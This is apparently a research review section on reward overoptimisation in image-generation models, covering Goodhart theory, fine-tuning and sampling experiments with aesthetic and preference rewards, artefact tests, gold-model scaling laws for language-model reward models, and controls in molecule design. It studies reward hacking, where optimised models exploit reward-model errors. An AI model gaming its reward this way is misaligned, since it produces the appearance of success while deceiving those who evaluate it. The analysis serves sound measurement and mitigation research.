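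In the three-kind example, the bound is close to the true change in r2. At b = 0.5 it guarantees a gain of at least 0.047, and the true gain is 0.061. At b = 1 the guaranteed and true gains are both about 0.013. At b = 2 the bound only rules out a loss of more than 1.01, and the true loss is 0.84. In the Gaussian example, it doesn't guarantee any gain at a KL divergence of 2 nats, although r2 gains 0.6. The bound has to hold for every pair of rewards with the given correlation, including pairs with a harmful tail, and the correlation alone doesn't show whether a pair has one.

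The condition about outputs that the base model never produces also matters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that the correlation does not restrict the true reward of such outputs. Exact tilting never produces them, but fine-tuning without a KL penalty can.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares the distribution that optimisation produces with the one that optimising the true reward would have produced. Let δ = (r2 − r1)/α be the scaled disagreement between the rewards. The KL divergence from the r1-tilted distribution to the r2-tilted one is

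∫₀¹ s·Var_s[δ] ds,

where Var_s is the variance under the distribution tilted by the mixture (1 − s)·r2 + s·r1. A disagreement that is the same for every image does no harm, because its variance is zero. Otherwise, what counts is how much the disagreement varies across the tilted distributions, and a reward model's average error on ordinary images doesn't measure that.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Another line of theory concerns how large the target reward's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the target reward as r1 = r2 + e, where r2 is the true utility and e is the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exponentially as x grows, meaning more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t.

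Their first theorem says that if r1 is heavy-tailed under the base model, there are distributions with an arbitrarily high mean r1 and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base. Raising the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t produces such a distribution. This adds at least about c to the mean when t is large. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/P(r1 > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. A companion theorem extends this to policies that build an output step by step, provided each step's result is deterministic given the action and the reward depends only on the final output. The chain of denoising steps used in policy-gradient fine-tuning meets these conditions.

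If r2 is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change its mean only slightly. When the errors make r1 heavy-tailed, a model can reach any target reward with a small KL divergence, so r2 barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The covariance identity doesn't apply in this case, because the average of exp(b·r1) is infinite for every positive b and the tilted distribution therefore doesn't exist.

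When the error e and r2 both have light tails, the result depends on whether they are independent. If they are, and r2 has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that mean r2 grows without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. This is because exp(b·r1) = exp(b·r2)·exp(b·e), and with independence the second factor cancels on normalising, so r2 behaves as if it had been the target. The argument needs exp(b·e) to have a finite mean for every b, which their definition of a light tail does not quite guarantee.

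They also study a simpler optimisation that keeps only outputs with r1 above a threshold. As the threshold rises, mean r2 can again grow without limit if the error is independent and its tail shrinks faster than any exponential. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and r2's tail is sufficiently lighter, mean r2 returns to the base model's average. *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains the difference through the curve m(t), the mean r2 of outputs with r1 = t. With independent Gaussian error of variance σ², the slope of m is the variance of r2 among those outputs divided by σ², so it is never negative. With heavy-tailed error, a high score can become more likely to come from one very large error than from good quality plus a moderate error, and m then falls.

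If the error is independent of r2, optimisation may fail to raise mean r2, but it can't lower it below the base model's level. Whatever the error's tail, an output with a higher r2 is at least as likely to pass any given threshold, so selecting the outputs that pass can't reduce the mean. Mean r2 can fall below the base model's level only if the error depends on r2, as it does for the glitched images.

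Kwa and colleagues show that even an unbiased error can stop r2 from improving if the error depends on r2. In their example, r2 has a standard Gaussian distribution. The error averages zero at every value of r2, but has variance 4 when r2 is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the outputs with noisy scores. They give the limit of mean r2 as 0, but it is 1, because among the noisy outputs, those with r2 near 1 need the smallest error to reach a very high score. With either limit, mean r2 stops improving, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were light-tailed and independent of r2.

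Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language to find out which case applies in practice. One scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, and its scores looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search was far from exhaustive, but it found no sign of a heavy tail, and they suggest that dependence between error and utility explains the overoptimisation seen in language models.

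The case against heavy tails is stronger for several image scores because those scores are bounded. CLIPScore cannot exceed 2.5, and PickScore and HPSv2 also have maximum values because they are multiples of a cosine similarity. If optimising one of these scores lowers an unseen reward below the base model's level, heavy tails alone can't explain the drop.

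## What happens to unseen scores when image models are optimised for aesthetics or human preference?

Image models fine-tuned for the aesthetic score usually score poorly on human-preference rewards. When the target is a human-preference reward, the outcome depends more on the method, and in some experiments the unseen scores rose substantially. Among newer models trained by group-based reinforcement learning, some have poor unseen scores and others have improved ones, depending on how far training raises the target score.

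### The aesthetic score as target

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the aesthetic score. Their own methods, TDPO and TDPO-R, had higher ImageReward scores than DDPO and AlignProp at the same aesthetic score. TDPO is a policy-gradient method like DDPO, but its critic estimates a separate reward for each denoising step. TDPO-R also resets the critic's active neurons, and it improved on TDPO. Zhang and colleagues consider policy-gradient methods less prone to overoptimisation than backpropagation through the reward, which AlignProp uses.

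How often the optimiser updates the model also matters. In each epoch, DDPO generates a batch of images and trains on them. Its published code makes two updates per epoch, each averaged over 6,400 pairs of an image and a denoising step. TDPO makes 100 updates per epoch, so for a fair comparison the group also ran DDPO with 100 updates of 128 pairs each. The 100-update version of DDPO needed fewer reward queries to raise the aesthetic score, but it overoptimised more. Speed alone can't explain this, because the cross-reward curve compares the two versions at the same aesthetic score, however long each took to reach it. They must have changed the model in different ways to reach that score.

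Noise in the small updates is a plausible cause, because an update that averages over few images can fit the peculiarities of those images. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to build each TDPO update from many images at one denoising step, instead of from many steps of the same few images. TDPO has the same learning rate and number of updates as the faster DDPO but overoptimises less, so frequent updates need not be harmful. The two versions of DDPO are harder to compare, because the faster one also had a lower learning rate (0.0001 instead of 0.0003). A lower learning rate normally changes the model less per update, so it probably didn't cause the extra overoptimisation.

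The sample pictures suggest why ImageReward differed between methods. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp's images all had the same painted style. DDPO's looked like photographs, with sunlight from similar angles and similar grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so putting a shark on grass need not lower it, but ImageReward can penalise the mismatch. TDPO and TDPO-R produced both painted and photographic images, and their backgrounds suited the animals better. They also kept their lead on ImageReward for the eight animals and four short descriptions that were not among the 45 training prompts.

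Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning for 200 epochs with batches of 256 images. DDPO and AlignProp reached high aesthetic scores but scored low on the two unseen rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and their images were less diverse. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp changed little. The guidance methods DPS, FreeDoM and MPGD preserved the unseen scores and diversity but did not raise the aesthetic score much. HPSv2 and ImageReward were built differently, so a quirk of one of them is less likely to explain the low scores.

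TDPO did worse in this experiment than Zhang and colleagues' results might suggest, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it does not effectively reduce overoptimisation of the aesthetic score. Both findings can be right, because Zhang and colleagues claim that TDPO beats DDPO and AlignProp at an equal aesthetic score, which is possible even if all three end up with low unseen scores. Kim and colleagues also trained every method for the same number of epochs and plotted one point for each, so an earlier TDPO checkpoint might have looked better. They ran the official code under the name TDPO and don't mention TDPO-R, the version with neuron resets that Zhang and colleagues present as their best, so their result is weak evidence about that version.

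Images can score high on aesthetics without scoring low on unseen rewards. Kim and colleagues' sampling-time method, DAS, reached aesthetic scores similar to or better than those of the fine-tuned models, and it preserved HPSv2 and ImageReward much as the guidance methods did. But unseen scores can still fall when the model's weights are left unchanged. When the researchers ran their sampler without tempering, so that the reward had its full influence from the first, noisiest steps, ImageReward was low even with 32 candidate images. With tempering, four or eight candidates were enough for high scores on both rewards. Both versions have the same objective, so the difference must come from how well they approximate its solution.

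The missing prompt probably accounts for part of the problem with the aesthetic score. In their later work on few-step models, Zhang and colleagues call it a more challenging target than PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward for this reason. Kim and colleagues' experiments with a mixed reward show the effect in one picture. They optimised

w × aesthetic score + (1 − w) × 20 × CLIPScore

for several values of w, with prompts that included "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog". DAS drew the dog consistently only when w was below 0.9. At w = 0.9, one extra point of aesthetic score adds 0.9 to the objective, while a rise of 0.1 in CLIPScore, about half its usual range, adds only 0.2. At w = 0.7, the same two changes add 0.7 and 0.6. So even a method that preserves unseen scores well can start to drop parts of the prompt when nearly all the reward is for looks. The versions of DDPO and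 AlignProp in this comparison, which blend the weights of two separately fine-tuned models, left the dog out of some images at lower values of w too.

### A human-preference reward as target

PickScore and HPSv2 are closely related, so many changes that raise one should raise the other. This makes a cross-reward test between them easier to pass, because an image that exploits a weakness of CLIP-H could score too highly on both.

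Zhang and colleagues trained on HPSv2 with 802 prompts from its dataset and evaluated with PickScore, then trained on PickScore with the 45 animal names and evaluated with HPSv2. In both cases, TDPO and TDPO-R had better unseen scores than DDPO and AlignProp at the same target score. The two experiments used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. A model trained only on single animal names has little opportunity to get better at following a description, which is one of the things HPSv2 rewards.

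When Kim and colleagues used PickScore as the target, the fine-tuned models again tended to score high on PickScore but poorly on HPSv2 and ImageReward. TDPO, by contrast, raised PickScore too little. DAS did better than the fine-tuned models on every measure, including PickScore.

The DAS results are the clearest case of unseen scores rising with the target score. The table shows them for two base models, along with a version of SDXL trained with Diffusion-DPO.

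| | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 with DAS | SDXL | SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | SDXL with DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target for DAS) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.23 | 0.255 |
| HPSv2 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.29 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Truncated CLIP entropy | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| Mean LPIPS distance | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.61 | 0.608 |

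These gains are large compared with those from switching to a bigger base model. Moving from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the much larger SDXL adds only 0.001 to HPSv2 and 0.41 to ImageReward, whereas applying DAS to Stable Diffusion 1.5 adds 0.019 and 0.65. ImageReward and HPSv2 rise with PickScore at fairly similar rates on both base models. For each 0.01 that DAS adds to PickScore, ImageReward rises by about 0.18 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.19 on SDXL, and HPSv2 rises by 0.005 and 0.007. Diversity hardly changes on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the mean LPIPS distance increases on SDXL.

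The rise in ImageReward is the stronger evidence of a general improvement. HPSv2 and PickScore could share errors because both are built on CLIP-H, but ImageReward isn't built on CLIP. All three could still share a broader bias, for example if each group of annotators liked bright colours and the rewards exaggerated that preference.

In Kim and colleagues' runs, picking the best of up to 128 candidates (best-of-N) also raised PickScore and HPSv2, though beyond a certain point more candidates added little. Picking the best of 128 images shifts the distribution by less than 4 nats of KL divergence. This is mild optimisation, so the target reward's rare errors are less likely to dominate the selected images.

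Diffusion-DPO, in the fourth column of the table, fine-tunes the generator directly on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other, without optimising a reward. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 version that Kim and colleagues also tested was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. A higher PickScore is therefore weak evidence that such a model has improved in general, even though it wasn't optimised for PickScore directly.

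On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward from 0.82 to 1.24. Kim and colleagues report PickScore and HPSv2 to only two decimal places, so Diffusion-DPO's PickScore of 0.23 could mean anything from no gain to a gain of about 0.01, and the same is true of HPSv2. Even if its PickScore rose by the full 0.01, Diffusion-DPO achieved over 70% of DAS's gain in ImageReward with about a third of DAS's gain in PickScore. This may be because training on people's choices avoids some of a reward model's errors. But early gains in PickScore may raise ImageReward the most under any method, and the table has no DAS result at the lower PickScore to test this.

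### Flow models and group-based reinforcement learning

Recent work has moved to larger flow models and group-based methods such as Flow-GRPO. He and colleagues used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rule-based targets rather than learned preferences. One measured how accurately the image reproduced a piece of text. The other, GenEval, checks whether the objects in an image have the right number, colours and positions. The experiment therefore shows how aesthetic and preference scores change when they are the unseen rewards and the target is more objective.

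The table leaves out the group's own method, GARDO, which uses two of these scores during training. The table's PickScore and CLIPScore values are on a scale 100 times larger than the one used earlier.

| Training | Target score | Aesthetic | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIPScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | text 0.58, GenEval 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 28.2 | 9.70 |
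| Text, standard GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 4.67 | 21.82 | 0.61 | 27.9 | 8.11 |
| Text, modified GRPO without KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.88 | 22.05 | 0.68 | 28.0 | 8.32 |
| Text, modified GRPO with KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 22.45 | 0.90 | 28.6 | 9.89 |
| GenEval, standard GRPO without KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 28.4 | 6.73 |
| GenEval, modified GRPO without KL penalty | 0.94 | 4.91 | 22.06 | 0.79 | 28.5 | 6.91 |
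| GenEval, modified GRPO with KL penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.5 | 0.97 | 28.7 | 10.17 |

The modification removes a step from how GRPO compares images within a group. The standard version divides the difference between each image's score and the group average by the group's standard deviation. If all the images score almost the same, this turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences into a strong training signal. Leaving out the division reduced the drops in unseen scores at almost the same target score, but every score that had fallen was still below the base model's.

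Without a KL penalty, training for accurate text lowered all five unseen scores. Training for GenEval lowered four of them but slightly raised CLIPScore, which measures how well the image fits the prompt. A model can therefore follow prompts better and still produce worse-looking images. He et al. found noisy images with blurred backgrounds and faint ripples along edges. They also measured diversity as the average distance between images in the feature space of another vision network. It fell from 21.84 to 18.15 after standard training for text and to 15.6 after standard training for GenEval.

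With a KL penalty, all five scores ended at or above the base model's level for both targets. But the penalty also limited the gains in target reward, so the runs with and without it are not compared at equal target reward. A model trained for text without a penalty must pass through an accuracy of 0.86 before reaching 0.92, and its unseen scores may have been just as good at that stage. Only a full curve of unseen scores against target reward for each setting would show whether the penalty improves the trade-off or has the same effect as stopping early.

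Across the runs, the unseen scores rise and then fall, as the theory predicts when high-scoring bad images are rare in the base model. As GenEval goes from 0.63 to 0.81 to 0.94, ImageReward goes from 0.83 to 0.97 to 0.79, and HPSv3 from 9.70 to 10.17 to 6.91. For text, HPSv3 goes from 9.70 to 9.89 to 8.32, so most of the gain in accuracy came with no loss in HPSv3, and the last 0.06 came with a large one. Because these points come from separate runs with different penalties, they are consistent with a single curve that rises and then falls but don't establish one.

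A model can still learn something useful when its preference scores fall. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the same base model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The base model got this right 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training without a KL penalty, 27% with a weak penalty and 9% with a stronger one. The skill carried over to a number outside the training data, but much less with the stronger penalty.

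### Which rewards produce which artefacts

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tracked eight scores during training and examined the flaws in the images. They used Janus-Pro-1B, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens instead of removing noise, so their results may not apply exactly to diffusion models. They trained one copy on HPSv2, one on the output of the object detector Grounding DINO, and one on ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They trained a fourth copy on HPSv2 and the detector together. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

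Most gains were limited to scores of the same kind as the target. Training on HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for getting the right objects and matching the prompt. Training on the detector or on ORM lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and a separate measure of image quality. PickScore did not rise consistently under any target, even HPSv2, the reward it most resembles. Training on the combined target produced steadier and more moderate changes.

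The HPSv2 run also became unstable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Hong and colleagues plot it only up to that point. HPSv2 therefore looks like a riskier target for long training than the other two, at least with this model and these settings.

The model trained on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but its images were often oversaturated and the objects in them less accurate. Adding the detector to the training target did not fix this. The models trained on the detector or on ORM drew simple scenes with the requested objects in the centre. A detector can parse such images easily, but they were less varied and less realistic.

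Other faults appeared under every target. Hong and colleagues show images with misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair sharing a prompt, with visible artefacts in only one of the two images. They then counted how often each reward scored the clean image higher, with ties counting as half.

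| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Artefact image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |

HPSv2, the aesthetic score, the detector and ORM do not reliably penalise artefacts. HPSv2 scores the clean image higher only slightly more often than chance, and the aesthetic score is higher for the image with artefacts in more than half of cases. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gives the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290. The detector and ORM usually give both images the same score, since a toaster with a warped outline is still recognisable as a toaster.

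These scores have the same weakness when researchers use them as unseen rewards. If training on PickScore deformed people's hands, HPSv2 might not fall, so a rise in HPSv2 or in the aesthetic score is poor evidence that the images are free of such faults. ImageReward is more informative, which is a reason to take its low values in the aesthetic experiments seriously. However, it still gives a higher score to the faulty image in 62 of the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues did not include PickScore in this test.

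They also evaluated the trained models on WISE, a benchmark that rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Every trained model beat the base model on all three measures, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline in quality. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.410 after training on the detector, 0.452 after HPSv2, 0.475 after ORM and 0.481 after the combination. The model trained on the detector also improved in aesthetic quality on WISE, from 0.379 to 0.440, although its score from the aesthetic predictor had fallen during training. The models may have improved on average while acquiring conspicuous new faults. The sample pictures illustrate these faults but don't show how common they are.

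### Which scores fell, and at what strength

All these experiments are hard to place on one scale of optimisation strength. The penalty α is a poor measure of it, even for a method that aims at the tilted distribution. Kim and colleagues ran DAS on the aesthetic score with α = 0.01. If the base model's aesthetic scores were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, exact sampling at that α would raise the average by 0.5²/0.01 = 25 points, on a scale that ends at 10. Real scores can't follow a Gaussian that far, and a sampler with 16 candidates probably stops well short of the exact solution. The gain in the target reward is a better measure, but only for comparing runs with the same target and similar prompts.

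| Target | Unseen rewards | Weaker optimisation | Stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | HPSv2, ImageReward | Preserved by guidance methods, with little gain in the target | Low after DDPO and AlignProp; preserved by DAS |
| PickScore | HPSv2, ImageReward | HPSv2 rose with best-of-N | Both rose with DAS; generally poor after fine-tuning |
| HPSv2 | Aesthetic score | Rose | Training collapsed after about 1,200 steps |
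| HPSv2 | PickScore | No consistent rise | Training collapsed after about 1,200 steps |
| HPSv2 | Object detector, ORM | Fell | Training collapsed after about 1,200 steps |
| Object detector or ORM | HPSv2, aesthetic score | Fell over the course of training | Fell over the course of training |
| Text accuracy | Aesthetic score, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 | Level or slightly higher at 0.86 | All fell at 0.92 to 0.93 |
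| GenEval | Aesthetic score, PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 | All rose at 0.81 | All fell at 0.94 to 0.95 |

Unseen scores were most likely to rise when the target and unseen rewards both measured human preference for an image given its prompt, or when optimisation stopped well short of the highest target score. They were most likely to fall when the target did not measure something that the unseen reward does. For example, the aesthetic score leaves out the prompt, and the object detector leaves out how the picture looks. Even in those cases, the outcome also depended on the optimisation method. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was optimised for the aesthetic score, DDPO and DAS both reached high aesthetic scores, but only DAS also kept HPSv2 and ImageReward high.

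## Does a lower unseen score prove that the model overfitted its reward?

A lower unseen score does not prove that the model overfitted its reward. When HPSv2 and ImageReward fall while the aesthetic score rises, this shows only that the rewards have diverged on the images the model now produces. A model overfits a reward when it raises the score through errors specific to that reward model, and at least three other things can lower an unseen score. The cause matters to a developer because a target reward full of errors needs replacing, while one that leaves something out may only need a second reward alongside it.

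### Four explanations of a fall

The usual explanation for a lower unseen score is that the optimiser exploited errors in the target reward, so the pictures score higher on the aesthetic predictor without looking any better. If so, scores on a second aesthetic predictor, trained on other people's ratings, should level off or fall. People asked only which picture looks better should not favour those made after optimisation.

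The two rewards may also measure different things. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so it can correctly score a shark on grass as an attractive picture while ImageReward correctly scores it as a poor match for "shark". In that case, a second aesthetic predictor's score should rise with the first's, and people should like the look of the new pictures but say that they match the prompt less well.

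When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the results fit this explanation better than overfitting. ICT, the other alignment score, rose almost as much as CLIP, and only the human-preference scores fell. The gain in alignment was therefore probably real, unless ICT shares CLIP's errors.

Hong and colleagues call the mismatch between scores in their runs a direct manifestation of reward hacking. That conclusion is premature for the model trained on an object detector. The detector wasn't built to judge beauty, so a lower aesthetic score doesn't show that the detector's outputs were wrong. The deformed tennis rackets are better evidence of a problem, although the detector may have correctly identified a racket in the picture.

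Fine-tuning may also have damaged the model in ways that have little to do with either reward. Updates that raise the aesthetic score on 45 animal names might also weaken the model's ability to count objects or draw a street scene. If so, abilities that neither reward measures should decline on prompts unlike the training prompts. A researcher could also repeat the training with the reward scores shuffled among the images, and stop when the model has moved equally far from the base model. If the unseen score falls just as much, the fall had little to do with what the target reward measures. Sampling-time methods offer a check that takes less compute, because they don't change the weights. Kim and colleagues got a low ImageReward score when they ran DAS without tempering, and damage to the model can't explain that result.

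Finally, the unseen reward may be wrong. It was trained on the output of ordinary generators, and a heavily optimised model can produce pictures unlike any of those. If this is why the score fell, people would judge the new pictures to be no worse on the quality the reward is meant to measure. This explanation is less likely when the scores from two differently built rewards both fall, as those from HPSv2 and ImageReward did in Kim and colleagues' aesthetic experiments.

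| Explanation | Second reward trained for the target's purpose | People judging the target's quality | People judging the unseen reward's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the target | Stalls or falls | See no improvement | May see a decline |
| Different qualities | Rises | See an improvement | See a decline |
| Lost ability | May rise or fall | May see an improvement | See a decline, and other abilities suffer too |
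| Errors in the unseen reward | Rises | See an improvement | See no decline |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same run. A model trained to raise an aesthetic score could exploit the aesthetic predictor's errors, leave out parts of the prompt and lose some of its ability to generate the right number of objects. The average ImageReward score would combine all three effects.

### When a high unseen score proves little

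A higher unseen score does not prove that the images improved, either. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on PickScore, evaluated it on HPSv2, and found that the gains transferred "fairly well". The images may have improved, but both reward models were fine-tuned from CLIP-H, so shared errors could also have raised both scores.

A small calculation shows how much shared errors can matter. Suppose the target is r = q + e_r and the unseen reward is u = q + e_u, where q is true quality and the e terms are errors. Let everything be jointly Gaussian, with both errors independent of q. By the covariance identity, as optimisation gets stronger,

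q rises at the rate Var(q),
u rises at the rate Var(q) + Cov(e_r, e_u),
r rises at the rate Var(q) + Var(e_r).

If q and the two rewards' errors each have a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, then for every unit of real improvement in q the unseen reward gains 1.5 and the target gains 2. If the errors are independent, the unseen reward gains exactly as much as q, however noisy that reward is. A noisy reward whose errors are independent of the target's is therefore a fairer test than an accurate one whose errors resemble the target's, although the noise means the test needs more images.

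Another experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests what such a shared error might look like. They trained one model on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score. It followed some prompts much better than the base model did. For example, it almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when asked to, whereas the base model did so less than half the time. But it sometimes produced detailed pictures even when the prompt called for a simple style. Combining three rewards did not prevent this, so all three may favour detail. Wang and colleagues describe a reward model as a lossy compression of what people want, in which good and bad outputs can end up with the same score. If two reward models lose the same information, checking one against the other won't reveal the resulting errors.

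Reward models often disagree about images even before any optimisation. Ba and colleagues tested four of them against human choices from Pick-a-Pic and Pick-High, a second set of human preferences. CLIP matched the human choice 60.3% of the time, the Human Preference Score (HPS) 72.9%, ICT 87.6%, and a fourth score called HP 88.5%. ICT's figure may be inflated, because the same group created ICT and Pick-High. If all four rewards judged the same pairs without ties, HPS and HP must disagree on at least 15.6% of pairs (the difference between their accuracies) and at most 38.6% (the sum of their error rates). For CLIP and HP, the range is 28% to 51%.

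For optimised images, Ba and colleagues report a joint domination rate, the share of images that score at least as high as a baseline on every reward and higher on at least one. With their own training method, the rate was 48.0% for two rewards and 17.1% for four. Four unrelated rewards, each with an even chance of rising, would give 6.25%, so the rewards agree to some extent. Part of that agreement may come from the training, which aimed at several rewards at once. About five images in six scored below the baseline on at least one of the four rewards, which average scores can hide.

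On Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and faulty images, random guessing would usually give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57, a range that includes HPSv2's result. DeQA and MANIQA, two models that rate image quality, had accuracies of 0.51 and 0.39. MANIQA scored the faulty image higher in 122 pairs, and the aesthetic score did so in 118. Neither gave tied scores for any pair, so both scored the faulty image higher in at least 38 pairs. Using MANIQA to check a model optimised for the aesthetic score would miss the fault in those pairs.

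Accuracy understates the usefulness of rewards that often tie. The object detector tied on most pairs but scored the clean image higher in 46 of the other 59. UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that outputs a score, tied on 92 pairs and scored the clean image higher in 86 of the other 110. Averaging over thousands of images can reveal a difference that a reward rarely detects but usually gets right, though it can't correct a reward that more often scores the wrong image higher.

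### A gold reward that supplies the labels

Training one reward on preference labels from another is one way to rule out a difference in what the two measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human judge with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the response with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model's responses for the proxy's score and recorded the gold score throughout.

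The gold score rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and R for the gain in gold score. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d).

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method, and this α is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the initial model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the initial level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

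Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept these because they fitted the results. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold there. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score declined later and more gently. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, so its effect was much like stopping early, but this result may depend on the training settings.

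This design rules out most explanations for a falling gold score, leaving errors in the proxy. The proxy learned to predict the gold model's choices, so both are meant to measure the same thing. The gold score is the truth by definition, so it can't be wrong. Best-of-n never changes the language model's weights, so a falling gold score under best-of-n can't come from lost ability.

A gap between the scores on the optimised reward and an unseen reward is weaker evidence of overfitting than a fall in the unseen score, because independent Gaussian noise in the optimised reward can cause a gap but not a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the optimised reward learned from.

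This control is limited because nobody knows how well the gold model represents people, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They add that reward models may be correlated with one another in ways that make the synthetic experiment unlike one with human judgements. All of their reward models used the same GPT-3 architecture. If the proxy and gold models share errors, the gold score will keep rising for longer than human approval would.

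*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score the proxy could deliver grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) and log M fitted about equally well, explaining 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

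They also derive an upper limit on the gain in gold score:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold score among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. This explains why the gold score stops rising but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof equals the expected gold score given the data, and maximising such a proxy more strongly never lowers the expected gold score. Real proxies evidently don't match the expected gold score this well. Both follow-ups also use a model as the judge, so neither tests the curves against human judgements.

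### Control scores in molecule design

Chemists who use generative models face the same problem with learned predictors of biological activity. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, added controls that don't need a gold model. They took three public datasets of molecules labelled as active or inactive against a protein (EGFR, JAK2 or DRD2) and split each at random into two parts. For each dataset they trained three random forests, which score a molecule by the share of their decision trees that predict "active". They trained the optimisation classifier on the first part, the model control on the same part with a different random seed, and the data control on the second part.

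Three generation algorithms then searched for molecules that scored highly on the optimisation classifier. That score rose, but both control scores ended lower than it on average and sometimes fell during the search. Renz and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had exploited quirks of the optimisation classifier and its training data. They recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising.

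Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that nobody had checked whether the three classifiers agreed before any optimisation. They set aside 10% of each dataset, added close chemical analogues to get smoother estimates, and scored these held-out molecules with all three classifiers. For the molecules that the optimisation classifier scored highest, its scores differed from the data control's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For EGFR, molecules with optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data-control scores below 0.2.

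Langevin and colleagues used held-out molecules to estimate the range of control scores that normally goes with each optimisation score. They then calculated the range to expect for the generated molecules if the same relationship held. The actual control scores never fell below that range. The failure also did not appear on two new tasks they built, where the classifiers agreed much better from the start.

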